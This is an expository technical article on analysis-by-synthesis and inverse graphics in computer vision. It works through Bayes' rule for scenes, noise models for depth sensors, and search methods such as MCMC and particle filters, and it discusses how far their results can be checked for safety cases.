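# Analysis-by-synthesis and inverse graphics as checkable perception

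## Perception as inverting a model of how images are formed

Analysis-by-synthesis is an approach to perception that generates candidate explanations of sensor data, predicts the data each candidate would produce, and keeps the candidates whose predictions match. Researchers call it inverse graphics when the data are images and a computer-graphics program makes the predictions. Ordinary graphics turns a description of a scene (objects, shapes, positions, lights, a camera) into a picture, while inverse graphics starts with the picture and looks for the description. The more familiar approach to computer vision is to train a model on many example images until it can go straight from a new image to an answer such as "bear".

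### Why an image does not fix its scene

A camera loses information when it projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat image. In an idealised pinhole camera, the height of an object's image equals the focal length times the object's height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 50 mm, a real bear 2 m tall and 20 m away makes an image 5 mm high, and so does a 20 cm teddy bear 2 m away. For a given focal length, the image height depends only on the ratio of the object's height to its distance, so infinitely many combinations of height and distance produce the same image height.

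*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy world of this kind, in which a graphics engine draws a single bear. The only settings are whether the bear is real or a toy, how big it is (real bears are mostly big, toys mostly small), and how far away it stands. An observer who sees only the picture has to infer the bear's size and distance from it. If the toy were a perfect scale model under matching light, a sharper camera would not help, because a nearby toy and a distant real bear could produce identical pictures. The observer would need other information, such as a second viewpoint or some knowledge of where bears live.

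Size and distance are the simplest case of what vision scientists call the inverse problem. A scene produces only one image, but many different scenes could have produced that image. Yuille and Kersten note in *Vision as Bayesian inference* that similar objects can produce different images, that different objects can produce similar ones, and that a typical photograph may contain hundreds of overlapping objects. The image also doesn't determine which terms to describe the scene in. Peters and colleagues point out that a second graphics engine could describe the bear as a long list of surface points, with no setting for "size" or "kind", and still draw exactly the same pictures.

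### Learning the map or modelling the cause

One approach to the inverse problem is to learn the reverse direction from examples. Engineers train a discriminative model to map an input directly to a label or an estimate, without modelling how the input arose. Anything the model has learned about bears and distances is implicit in that mapping. Early versions gave only a decision, such as "face" or "non-face". Yuille and Kersten note that later ones approximate the probability of each answer given the image, which provides a measure of confidence in the decision.

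The other response is to write down or learn a model of how scenes produce images, and then invert it. A generative model is a probability model of how scenes arise and how they produce sensor data. It represents knowledge of the world separately from any particular question about an image, so in principle the same model can be used to answer many questions, such as what an object is, how far away it is, and what it hides.

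Peters and colleagues describe the discriminative approach as starting from a particular task and a limited amount of computation. They describe the generative approach as trying to make the best possible use of limited data, and leaving the amount of computation to be dealt with later through approximations. The generative approach can require a great deal of computation, since a system may have to consider an enormous number of scenes.

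Feedforward and generative approaches overlap. A large enough feedforward network (one that passes its input through a fixed series of layers) can in principle approximate any function, including the exact answer that inverting a generative model would give. Many generative systems also use a trained network to suggest scenes to try. For checking results, the useful distinction is whether a system has an explicit component that predicts an image from a scene.

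### Bayes' rule for scenes

Probability theory says how to run the inversion. Bayes' rule, applied to scenes, reads:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the model assigns to a scene before it receives the image. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of the observed image if that scene were the true one. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all scenes sum to one, is the posterior, the probability of each scene given the image. The rescaling factor is the same for every scene, so comparing scenes doesn't require it. Mumford, in *Pattern Theory*, calls the likelihood term the "imaging model".

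Computing the likelihood requires a renderer and a noise model. The renderer is a program that computes the image a fully specified scene would produce. This image almost never matches the recorded one exactly, because real sensors are noisy and renderers simplify, so the noise model assigns a probability to each sensor reading given the rendered value. The pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images are called residuals. Under the usual noise models, a scene that leaves small residuals has a high likelihood.

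If the real bear at 20 m and the toy at 2 m render to the same picture, their likelihoods are equal and the prior alone decides between them. In a child's bedroom, the prior overwhelmingly favours the toy. Suppose instead that the photograph comes from a forest, where the prior favours the real bear by 20 to 1, and that a closer look reveals a mark like a stitched seam, which is 50 times more probable on a toy than on a real bear. The posterior odds are then 50 to 20 for the toy, a probability of about 71%. These numbers are invented, but a real system does the same arithmetic over far more scenes. Someone who disputes the 71% can identify whether they reject the prior odds or the probabilities assigned to the seam.

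Mumford uses probability to cope with incomplete data, which does not imply that the world behaves randomly. A listener can understand a sentence without knowing the exact acoustics of the room, and a model can replace such irrelevant detail with a simplified probability distribution. Mumford also distinguishes several things one might want from the posterior. Sometimes the most probable scene is enough, but when several quite different scenes remain plausible and more evidence may arrive, it is usually better to keep a fuller description of the alternatives.

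### From Helmholtz to computer vision

The idea is much older than computers. Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist, set it out in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics*, published in full in 1867. According to Patton's *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*, Helmholtz held that outside objects cause sensations, but that nothing in a nerve signal resembles the object behind it. He thought the mind gets from effect to cause by something like inference, which is mostly unconscious and builds on past experience. In his formulation, people see whatever objects would have to be present to produce the same impression on the nerves.

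Patton develops one of his examples, the cast shadow. A walker in a strange city at dusk sees a long shadow on the pavement and takes it for the shadow of a building with a window swinging open. The shadow actually belongs to a ship in a harbour across the way, and the "window" is a sail. When the walker realises this, he sees the scene arranged differently, although the shadow has not changed.

Helmholtz had no procedure that a machine could follow, but Roberts (1963) gave one in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, an MIT doctoral thesis on what later became known as the "blocks world". Mackworth (1976), in *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems*, describes how the program worked. The first stage reduced a photograph to a line drawing. The second stage could stretch, turn, move and join three solids: a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. It used the arrangement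 of faces and corners in the drawing to pick a candidate solid, paired corners of the solid with corners of the drawing, and calculated the transformation that would carry one set onto the other. Four pairs are enough for that calculation. With more, the program found the best overall fit and used the leftover error to measure the mismatch. If the error was too large, the program rejected the solid and tried another. If the fit was acceptable, it deleted the lines it had explained and started again on the rest.

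Fitting a model to the picture determined everything about an object except its distance from the camera. To find the distance, Roberts's 1963 program assumed that the object's lowest face rested on the ground. The program already had to resolve the ambiguity between size and distance, and it used what is now the standard remedy, outside knowledge that the picture cannot confirm.

A good fit could also mislead. Mackworth (1975), in *How to See a Simple World*, read the published method closely and found several failures. One involves a compound block drawn without perspective, so that its receding edges stay parallel. A stretched cube matches two of the visible faces exactly, even though those faces do not belong to a single cube, and the error measure does not detect the mistake. With perspective, converging lines would expose it, but only if the line drawing were accurate enough to show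 the convergence, which Mackworth doubted.

Roberts's test was geometric, and a solid either fitted or did not. The probabilistic side owes much to the mathematician Ulf Grenander's pattern theory, which he described to Mukhopadhyay, in *A Conversation with Ulf Grenander*, as something like a mathematics of knowledge representation. He published his main book on it, *General Pattern Theory*, in 1993. Mumford credits Grenander with stressing a simple and demanding test of any generative model, which is to draw random samples from it and see how closely they resemble real signals. Real signals have many layers of structure, and a model usually captures only a few, so the samples tend to show what is missing. According to Mumford, speech researchers turned to statistical methods in the 1970s, but vision researchers resisted them until the 1990s, when computers became powerful enough to handle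 images this way.

By 2006 Yuille and Kersten had described a version that worked on natural photographs. In their scheme, fast discriminative detectors propose objects, and generative models accept or reject the proposals by comparing them with the image. In one of their examples, a detector mistakes tree bark for a face. The full model has to explain the whole image, including the bark, and it rejects the face because a model of the tree explains that region better. They acknowledged that richer models can make images more ambiguous. If the vocabulary contains only plain letters, an image made of letters is nearly unambiguous. If it also contains bars and broken fragments, the same marks might be a letter B behind a bar or some loose pieces that happen to line up. They also allowed a system to accept a very strong proposal without any comparison, which saves time but leaves that proposal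 unchecked.

### The dispute over human vision

Some cognitive scientists claim that people see in roughly this way, by inverting an internal model of how scenes produce patterns on the retina. The idea is appealing partly because perception fills in what the senses miss. Mumford cites a 1970 experiment in which Warren and Warren replaced one sound in a spoken sentence with noise. Listeners heard "heel" when the sentence ended in "shoe" and "wheel" when it ended in "car", and did not notice that anything was missing.

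In *Efficient analysis-by-synthesis in vision* (2015), Yildirim, Kulkarni and colleagues built an inverse-graphics model of face perception and compared it with 24 people. Each person saw a face for three-quarters of a second, then a second face in a different pose or light, and judged whether the two were the same person. People were right 78% of the time on average, and so was the model. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team made the test faces with the same graphics model that their system inverts, and set the system's cut-off for "same" at the value that gave its best score. They call a match on average accuracy a crude criterion, and they went on to compare the model with people's answers pair by pair.

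The theory has had opponents from the start. Ewald Hering, Helmholtz's contemporary, held that the perception of space rests on innate mechanisms in the eyes and nerves and needs no inference. A more recent objection concerns speed, and Yuille and Kersten accept that people make some visual judgements too quickly for a round of checking to take place. Colombo and Series ask whether the success of Bayesian models in describing observers gives any reason to think that brains are themselves Bayesian. Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, denies that such models are a good solution to the inverse problem. Peters and colleagues, who come in roughly equal numbers from the two camps, suspect that the brain uses some hybrid algorithm that nobody has yet identified. Whether or not brains invert a graphics model, engineers can build machines that do.

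### A label or a scene

Given the photograph of the bear, a classifier might return "bear" with a score of 0.97. Someone who knows the right answer can check the label, and someone with a large test set can measure how often labels with that score are correct. But the label doesn't predict the pixels of this photograph, so it can't be checked against them.

An inverse-graphics system returns a scene, such as a bear of a certain size and distance, with the lighting and camera position specified. Anyone with the renderer can turn that scene back into a picture and compare it with the original to see where they differ. In *Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the result is a program for Blender, a widely used 3D graphics package, so a user can open it and change the lighting or look at the objects from another side.

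The difference matters most where engineers argue for the safety of an AI system relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's environment, as in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI". Such an argument shows that if the world is as the model describes, the system will not cause some specified harm. A machine that acts on camera images also needs perception to estimate the current state of the world. A proof that a vehicle will brake in time for anything 20 m ahead does not apply if the obstacle is actually 2 m away. Such a proof can use a scene with explicit objects and distances, and an engineer can test that scene against the sensor data. But the toy at 2 m and the bear at 20 m render to the same picture, so a scene can pass that test perfectly and still be wrong about the distance by a factor of ten. This raises the questions of how much of an inverse-graphics result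 an outsider can check, and how much of a safety argument can rest on the part that passes.

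## Scene prior, renderer and noise model

An outsider can check an inverse-graphics result only to the extent that the generative model of images is written down explicitly. With an explicit model, another person can draw random scenes from the prior, render any scene they describe (including one the system never considered), and compute how probable the recorded image would be if that scene were real. The quantities that describe a scene also need a meaning outside the model, such as a width in metres or a rotation in degrees.

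Many generative models fail this test. A neural network that turns a list of random numbers into pictures of cars is a generative model, but usually nobody can say what the fortieth number does to the car. *Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) builds its scene prior from a network of this kind and a second network that converts the first one's picture into three dimensions. The prior admits whatever scenes the two networks can produce together, and the only practical way to find out what those scenes are is to generate some and look at them.

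*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) writes out its prior for a robot looking at a table. Every object touches the table, and no object stands on another. All object types are equally likely, and an object is equally likely to rest on any of the six faces of its bounding box. Because the prior is written out, a reader can see that it gives zero probability to a mug on top of a carton, however well that scene would match the image.

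### The 2013 graphics programs

*Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2013) presents two complete models, each with under 20 lines of probabilistic code. The models are probabilistic programs, which make random choices. A general-purpose algorithm can then work backwards from observed data to the choices that probably produced them.

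Both models have the same four components. The prior is a scene generator, which makes random choices about what the scene contains and where. The renderer uses ordinary graphics software, and a likelihood model scores its picture against the recorded image. Finally, a set of control variables adjusts how sharply the renderer draws and how closely the two images have to agree. The system infers the control variables along with the scene, so nobody has to fix them in advance. In symbols, with S for the scene, X for the control variables and f for the renderer:

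p(S | image) ∝ ∫ p(S) p(X) p(image | f(S, X), X) dX

This is Bayes' rule with an added integral that averages over every setting of the control variables. A scene's match to the image therefore counts at every level of sharpness, weighted by the prior probability of that level.

One program reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and digits that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Its scene generator allows up to ten characters. Each has a 50% chance of being present, is equally likely to be any of 26 letters and 10 digits, and can have any position, any size up to a limit and any rotation up to 20 degrees either way. The renderer draws and blurs each character, pastes the characters together and blurs the result. The program also blurs the CAPTCHA it is reading, then compares the two images pixel by pixel. It assumes that their differences follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve)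 and treats the width of the curve as another unknown.

Anyone who reads the code can tell what the program lacks. It has no dictionary, so "XQ7" is as likely as "CAT". It also had no rotation until the team added one line of code to handle CAPTCHAs from AOL. The line count slightly understates how much an auditor would have to read, because the renderer and the image comparison are separate Python programs.

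A sharp letter in nearly the right place can match an image worse than no letter at all, so a search that mostly accepts improvements easily gets stuck. With adjustable blur, the program can place a new letter as a smudge and sharpen it once the position and identity are about right. In a comparison of five runs of each version, runs with a fixed, sharp renderer got stuck at wrong answers, while runs with adjustable blur did much better. Mansinghka and colleagues concluded that adjustable fidelity appears to be necessary for reliable results. However, blur also makes the output harder to check, since enough of it makes almost any two pictures agree. A small residual is therefore weak evidence until the checker knows how much blur the program used. The priors favour small amounts, and the program reports the final amount.

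The test set contained over 40 CAPTCHAs from sites such as TurboTax, E-Trade and AOL, plus others that the team made to be especially cluttered. The program detected 70.6% of the characters, while Tesseract, a general-purpose text-recognition system with more than 10,000 lines of code, detected 37.7%. The team ran Tesseract to gauge how hard the images were. A classifier trained on CAPTCHAs would have been a fairer comparison, so the gap is weak evidence about generative models in general. The test is more informative about how the program handles images that violate its assumptions in different ways. TurboTax cuts through the strokes of its letters and AOL warps them. The renderer could do neither, but its adjustable blur and noise compensated for much of the mismatch.

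The other program finds the road in a photograph taken from a car. A scene consists of the road's width and height, the size of its lanes and its offset from the camera. The prior assumes that the road has two lanes and is very likely to be in view. The renderer divides the image into lane, road, left ground and right ground, rather than drawing a realistic picture. To score a division, the team sorted the colours of a training image into 20 groups and recorded how often each group occurred in each region. A scene scores well if the pixels in each of its regions have colours that were common in that region of the training image.

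The team tested this program on 80 frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving footage. It separated lane from non-lane with 74.60% accuracy using colour tables from ten training images, and with 64.56% accuracy using the best single table. A conventional lane detector reached 68.31%, but it started with the camera's parameters and a rough division of each image, both of which the graphics program had to infer. The two versions of the program used the same geometry, so the ten-point difference comes entirely from how they model colour. Without the scene prior, the same colour tables gave extremely noisy results.

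Mansinghka and colleagues also show the program's results at an intersection, which its model of a single two-lane road cannot represent. The sampled answers spread over several quite different roads, while on an ordinary frame they lay close together. An auditor would like a system to become less certain when its assumptions fail, but two frames can't establish that it generally will, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee it. Whether a wrong model gives an uncertain or a confident answer depends heavily on the noise model.

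### Five depth readings

Suppose a depth sensor, which measures distance, returns these readings for a row of five pixels: 3.0, 2.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.1 m. Two scene hypotheses both place a wall 3 m away and a box, two pixels wide, 2 m away. The box covers pixels 2 and 3 in hypothesis A, and pixels 3 and 4 in hypothesis B. Rendering each hypothesis just means writing down its distance at each pixel. Subtracting these rendered values from the readings gives the residuals.

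| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (m) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| A, rendered | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A, residual | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, rendered | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B, residual | 0 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A fits better, but the system needs a noise model to calculate how much better. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m and independent from pixel to pixel. The natural logarithm of the likelihood is then a constant minus the sum of the squared residuals divided by 2σ², which here is 0.02. The squared residuals add up to 0.02 for A and 2.02 for B, so the log-likelihood is 1 below the constant for A and 101 below it for B. The difference is 100 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the odds favor A by roughly 3 × 10⁴³ to 1.

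Nobody who has worked with a depth sensor should believe that number. It follows from the assumption that an error of 1 m, ten standard deviations, practically never happens. Real sensors do occasionally return nonsense, and a more honest noise model includes it. Suppose that each pixel has a 10% chance of being an outlier, a reading unrelated to the scene that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 5 m range. The probability density of a reading with residual r becomes:

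0.9 × Gaussian(r) + 0.1 × 1/5

A perfect reading now has a density of 0.9 × 3.99 + 0.02, or 3.61. A reading that is off by 1 m has a density of 0.02, nearly all of it from the outlier term, so the ratio is about 181. The two hypotheses differ only at pixels 2 and 4, where A is exactly right and B is off by 1 m, so the odds in favor of A are 181 squared, or about 33,000 to 1.

The answer depends on the assumptions. The last row of this table shows the result if pixels 2 and 4 have a 10% chance of failing together, perhaps because of one burst of interference, and never fail separately.

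| Noise model | Odds for A over B |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.1 m | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 |
| Gaussian, 0.5 m | 55 to 1 |
| Gaussian, 1 m | 2.7 to 1 |
| Gaussian, 0.1 m, with 1% outliers | 3.9 million to 1 |
| Gaussian, 0.1 m, with 10% outliers | 33,000 to 1 |
| Gaussian, 0.1 m, with 30% outliers | 2,300 to 1 |
| As with 10% outliers, but pixels 2 and 4 fail together | 3,600 to 1 |

Every row has the same readings, scenes and residuals, and every row favours A. The noise model alone changes the confidence in A, by more than forty orders of magnitude. This matters when there is other evidence. If earlier frames had favoured B by 100,000 to 1, a system whose noise model allows for 10% outliers would still favour B, by about 3 to 1. With the narrow Gaussian, two pixels would outweigh the earlier frames and the system would switch to A.

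Larger images make the problem worse. A depth image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 readings. If the model treats the readings as independent, and one scene's log-likelihood is higher by only 0.01 nats per reading, the total difference is again 100 nats. A small systematic flaw in the renderer can therefore make a system practically certain of the wrong scene.

### Where noise models come from

Roboticists who work with range finders build their noise models from a list of the ways in which the sensor goes wrong. The version in *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (2014) adds up four terms, each weighted by how often that kind of reading occurs:

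p(z) = π₁ p_hit(z) + π₂ p_occl(z) + π₃ p_rand(z) + π₄ p_max(z)

The "hit" term covers ordinary readings close to the true distance. The occlusion term covers readings that are too short because something not on the map was in the way. The uniform random term covers unexplained readings, such as phantom echoes and cross-talk between sensors. The last term covers failures in which the sensor reports its maximum range. Engineers still use this scheme. *LEMCA* (2026), a system for designing robot controllers, defines sensor grades from A (cleanest) to F (noisiest) by changing the weights and the width of the hit term.

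A list like this allows finer judgements than a single outlier rate. In the five-pixel example, hypothesis B has two large residuals of equal size, but the second is harder to explain. At pixel 2 the sensor read 2 m where B has the wall at 3 m, which any small object in front of the wall would explain. At pixel 4 the sensor read 3 m where B has a box at 2 m, so the beam would have had to pass through the box. A model with an occlusion term penalises the error at pixel 4 more heavily. An auditor can also dispute each term separately, such as the zero weight that every grade in LEMCA gives to short readings.

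Inverse-graphics systems for tabletop scenes use simpler mixtures. *3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) converts the rendered and recorded depth images into point clouds. Each recorded point either lies within a small fixed distance of some rendered point or is an outlier, which can be anywhere in the scene's volume. The probability is flat within that distance, so being closer to a given rendered point does not increase it. The team chose this shape over a Gaussian mainly because it made the computation about ten times faster. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the stated probabilities depend partly on what was fast to compute.

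Bayes3D infers the noise parameters from the image, with uniform priors on the outlier rate, from 0 to 1, and on the width of the Gaussian. Gothoskar and colleagues tested the effect of this by having the system identify 19 synthetic objects from corrupted depth images. On very noisy images, it confused more objects when they fixed the noise at a low value than when it inferred the noise. So assuming too little noise can produce wrong answers as well as excessive confidence.

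A system that infers the noise can accept a bad scene by treating most of the image as outliers. Readers can detect this if the system reports the outlier rate with the scene, since a rate of 60% means the scene accounts for less than half of what the sensor recorded.

Some systems avoid probabilities and accept any scene whose rendering comes within a set tolerance of the data, but this rule still implies a noise model. Wilkinson proved in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results* (2008) that accepting simulations in this way gives exactly the right posterior for a different model, one in which the data equal the simulation plus an error whose distribution is set by the acceptance rule. For example, a tolerance of 0.15 m on each reading amounts to assuming that errors up to 0.15 m are all equally likely and that larger ones never occur, which makes hypothesis B impossible.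 An engineer who sets a tolerance for convenience is therefore still making a claim about the sensor, and an auditor can ask for the measurements that support it.

### Colour, depth, features or objects

The designer of a system also decides what the renderer should predict. Colour pixels allow the most direct check, since anyone can compare the rendering with the photograph, but they are also the hardest to predict correctly. Predicting them requires information about the lighting, materials, surface patterns and camera settings, all of which are irrelevant to a robot that only has to pick up a mug. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, object that colour-based models include too much of this detail. These models need a separate 3D shape for every type of sedan, and their scores have many local optima, meaning wrong scenes that no small change improves. If the lighting is wrong,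 even an otherwise correct scene leaves large residuals all over the image. The designer can widen the noise model to allow for them, but this also makes errors of shape harder to detect.

Depth avoids most of these difficulties. An ideal depth image depends only on the shapes, their positions and the camera, so a red box has the same depth image as a blue one. Graphics hardware already computes depth as it draws. The residuals are in metres, so an engineer can point the sensor at a wall a known distance away and measure the spread of its noise. No comparable measurement exists for a lighting model's error, at least not one that would carry over to another room. Depth also removes the ambiguity between size and distance, since a depth sensor with enough range can distinguish the toy bear at 2 m from the real one at 20 m.

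*3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much depth contributes. Its system estimates the position and orientation of known household objects, using a score that combines depth with features that a neural network extracts from the colour image. The full system reached an average recall of 84.85%, which is the share of estimates within the permitted error, averaged over several error measures and thresholds. Recall fell to 61.57% without the colour features in the score and to 50.85% without depth. Although removing depth did more harm, colour is needed to distinguish two tins of the same size with different labels, because their depth images are the same. Recent systems often use both, including the robot-grasping system in *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026).

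The case for depth assumes that the sensor measures it correctly, which some surfaces prevent. *When Depth Lies* (2026), which covers mirrors and other difficult surfaces, explains that a sensor pointed at a transparent object may return no reading, or the distance to whatever is behind it. If the box in hypothesis B were made of glass, a reading of 3 m at pixel 4 would be normal. The paper also warns that a depth map can look plausible in every local region and still put objects in the wrong place. In simulations for *Reflection-Robust 6DoF Object Tracking with Light Fields* (2026), the quality of depth from ordinary sensors fell sharply as surfaces became more mirror-like.

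Errors also depend on distance, viewing angle and ambient light. *Geometry-Aware Sparse Depth Sampling for High-Fidelity RGB-D Depth Completion in Robotic Systems* (2025) points out that they vary across pixels and surfaces, which contradicts the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed noise. A shiny tabletop can corrupt hundreds of neighbouring readings at once. If the noise model treats these errors as independent, inference will strongly favour a scene that explains the readings without them.

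Sometimes the depth is estimated rather than measured. *GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) tracks moving objects in ordinary video. Its "observed" data are 3D points with velocities, computed from depth and motion estimates that pretrained networks extract from the video. Its generative model is explicit, and its source code takes up only a few kilobytes. But a small residual shows only that the scene agrees with the networks' estimates, which is a weaker result than agreement with a sensor. If the depth network misjudges a distance, the residuals won't reveal it.

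Another option is to compare processed versions of the two images. *Inverse Graphics with Probabilistic CAD Models* (Kulkarni, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2014) reduces both the photograph and the rendering to outlines to remove what it calls "extreme pixel variability". Its score uses the average distance from each point on a rendered outline to the nearest outline in the photograph. People can still judge the match between outlines by eye, and the team traced most of its failures with human poses to poor outlines around the arms. However, the score ignores outlines in the photograph that the scene does not account for, so an extra person could appear in the photograph without making the score worse. The team had a good reason for this choice, since photographs are full of irrelevant edges, but an auditor cannot use the score to find out what the system overlooked.

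NeMo compares learned features instead of colours. Each point on its 3D model carries a list of numbers, which the system renders and compares with the numbers that a neural network computes from the photograph. Wang and colleagues trained the network to ignore differences in colour and shape between cars, for example, but to distinguish the front tyre from the back. The resulting score is smooth enough that simple step-by-step improvement usually finds the right orientation. NeMo also has a robust noise model, in which a switch at each location selects a background model wherever the object fits badly. The switches produce a map, which people can inspect, of the places where something seems to block the view.

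NeMo still estimated orientation well when Wang and colleagues replaced the detailed car shape with a plain cuboid. This is convenient for engineers, but it means that a good match in feature space is little evidence that the rendered shape is correct. Feature differences also have no physical unit, so nobody can calibrate them against a wall at a known distance. The score Zhou and colleagues use isn't a proper probability of the image, because the features at each pixel depend on the whole picture and the terms no longer add up to one. It can rank scenes, but the odds it implies need separate testing before anyone relies on them. Matching features is still attractive where renderings look unlike real photographs, so Kiruga and colleagues switch from pixels to learned features plus depth.

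The coarsest comparison uses whole objects. The system predicts, for example, that the next frame will contain a car in a certain place, then compares that prediction with what a detector finds in the frame. This suits the way engineers argue for safety. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides an autonomous system into perception, which maintains an internal model of the world, and action, which uses that model to plan. One part of the safety case is then to ensure that the model is accurate. A report that a predicted car is missing describes the model in the terms the planner uses, and is much easier to act on than 10,000 residuals.

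But the detector is usually a discriminative model, and the comparison starts only after it has run. If it misses a pedestrian in frame after frame, the internal model and its prediction contain no pedestrian either, so the prediction error is zero. If the comparison used depth instead, the pedestrian would produce a patch of readings a few metres nearer than the rendered street.

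## Searching for the scene that explains an image

A likelihood scores any proposed scene but doesn't determine which scenes to propose. Trying them all is impractical with more than a few objects, even on a small table. Suppose an engineer wants to find an object's position on a table one metre square to the nearest centimetre and its rotation to the nearest 5 degrees, and the object may rest on any of six faces. There are 100 × 100 × 72 × 6 possible poses, or about 4.3 million. A computer that scores a million scenes a second can try them all in under five seconds. Two such objects have about 19 trillion combinations, which would take the same computer about seven months. Five objects would take longer than the age of the universe.

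Inverse-graphics systems score only a tiny fraction of the possible scenes, so the quality of their answer depends on how they choose those scenes. Most choose them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, sequential Monte Carlo, coarse-to-fine enumeration or gradient descent, often in combination.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with one complete scene and keeps changing it. In the best-known version, Metropolis-Hastings, the algorithm first proposes a changed scene S′, which might be the current scene S with one mug moved 2 cm. It renders S′ and multiplies the likelihood by the prior to get a score. It then accepts S′ with this probability:

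min(1, [p(image | S′) p(S′) q(S′ → S)] / [p(image | S) p(S) q(S → S′)])

Here q(S → S′) is the probability of proposing S′ from S. If the algorithm rejects S′, it keeps S and counts it again. The rescaling factor in Bayes' rule cancels out of the fraction.

The five depth readings from the sensor example illustrate the rule under the noise model with 10% outliers. Each proposal slides the two-pixel box one pixel left or right, so the q terms cancel too. A chain that starts with the box on pixels 4 and 5 accepts a move to pixels 3 and 4 (hypothesis B), which score about 12,000 times better, and then a move to pixels 2 and 3 (hypothesis A). From A, it accepts a step back to B only about once in 33,000 attempts. In a long run, the share of time the chain spends at each position approaches that position's posterior probability, which is 99.99% for A if all positions have the same prior.

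The chain converges from any starting point, provided that its moves can eventually lead from any possible scene to any other and that it does not cycle with a fixed period. Gothoskar and colleagues proved convergence for one component of 3DP3, a move that changes which object rests on which. N objects can be arranged in this sense in (N + 1)^(N − 1) ways, which is 16 for three objects and more than two billion for ten. They showed that a sequence of moves leads from any arrangement to any other, so the chain converges as long as the model gives every arrangement a non-zero probability. The proof does not establish how many steps convergence takes.

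In practice, the difficulty is the number of steps. Suppose a scene contains two similar clamps and the chain has put each in the other's place. To swap them by small movements, it has to pass through scenes in which a clamp lies where the sensor recorded bare table. If one of those scenes is 100 nats worse than the current one, the chain will step into it about once in 3 × 10⁴³ attempts. Until then, every sample shows the same wrong arrangement, so the run looks like a confident answer. The designer can add a move that swaps two objects in one step, but must anticipate the need for it.

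Some moves add or remove an object, so the chain can also estimate whether an object is present. In a supplementary experiment with 3DP3, Gothoskar and colleagues gave a mug a 90% prior probability of being present and showed the system synthetic depth images in which only a large cracker box was visible. The posterior probability of a mug was 37% when the box's wide face was towards the camera, and 63% when the box stood closer and hid more of the scene. If the mug is present, the image is possible only when the mug is completely hidden, so the prior odds of 9 to 1 are multiplied by the fraction of mug positions that are hidden. A posterior of 37% implies that about 6.5% of positions are hidden, and 63% implies about 19%. The team estimated these probabilities from only 20 samples, so each has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and differences of a few points between their test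 scenes are not meaningful.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds up each scene in a population, called a particle, in stages. At each stage the algorithm extends every particle with a new guess, then weights the particle by the model's score divided by the probability of making that guess. It then usually resamples, copying particles with large weights and dropping those with small ones. When the stages are the frames of a video, engineers call the method a particle filter.

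Bayes3D, by Gothoskar and colleagues, builds up a scene one object at a time. The first stage explains the depth image with a single object, so it has to treat a large part of the image as outliers. The second stage adds another object, which leaves fewer readings unexplained and lowers the inferred outlier rate. This works only because the noise parameters can change along with the scene. If the designer fixed the outlier rate at a low value, every one-object scene would score very poorly, and the first stage would have little basis for choosing among them.

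As the number of particles grows, the weighted population approaches the posterior. With too few, the population can lose the true scene, and resampling then only copies wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with a synthetic video in which a sugar box slides behind a cracker box and reappears on the other side. With 400 particles, the population spread out over the hidden region and converged on the box again when it reappeared, but with 50 it lost the box. A likely reason is that a small population can easily miss the true position altogether. If that position lies in a region with 1% of the probability, the chance that every particle misses the region is 61% for 50 independent particles and 2% for 400. Each additional object makes this worse, because a particle has to match all the objects at once.

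### Coarse-to-fine enumeration

Enumeration becomes practical if the system searches a coarse grid first. For one object on one face, the table above has 720,000 poses. A grid with 10 cm and 30 degree spacing has 1,200 cells. Dividing the most promising cell into 1 cm and 5 degree steps adds 600 poses, so the system scores 1,800 poses instead of 720,000.

The search can miss the true pose because the system scores each cell by testing only a few points in it. If the true pose makes a narrow peak between those points, the cell gets a low score and the finer search never visits it. Bayes3D reduces this risk by choosing a cell at random, with probability proportional to its score, instead of always taking the best one. Because the system can calculate the probability of each choice, the weights in sequential Monte Carlo can correct for it. The results then still converge to the right posterior,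 as long as every cell has some chance of being chosen.

Gothoskar and colleagues weakened this guarantee slightly for speed. Their noise model in principle compares each recorded point with every rendered point, but they restricted the comparison to a window of nearby pixels. They acknowledge that this slightly biases the weights. Adding particles does not remove this bias.

A complete search of a fixed grid is guaranteed to find the best scene on that grid. With a proven bound on how much the score can change between grid points, it could also certify that no better scene exists anywhere, but none of the systems described here provides such a certificate.

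### Differentiable rendering

Gradient descent uses more information from each rendering. A differentiable renderer calculates how every pixel would change if each continuous quantity in the scene changed slightly. The algorithm uses these derivatives to find the direction that improves the score fastest, takes a small step in that direction and renders again. For a scene with hundreds of continuous quantities, this is far more efficient than guessing which of them to change.

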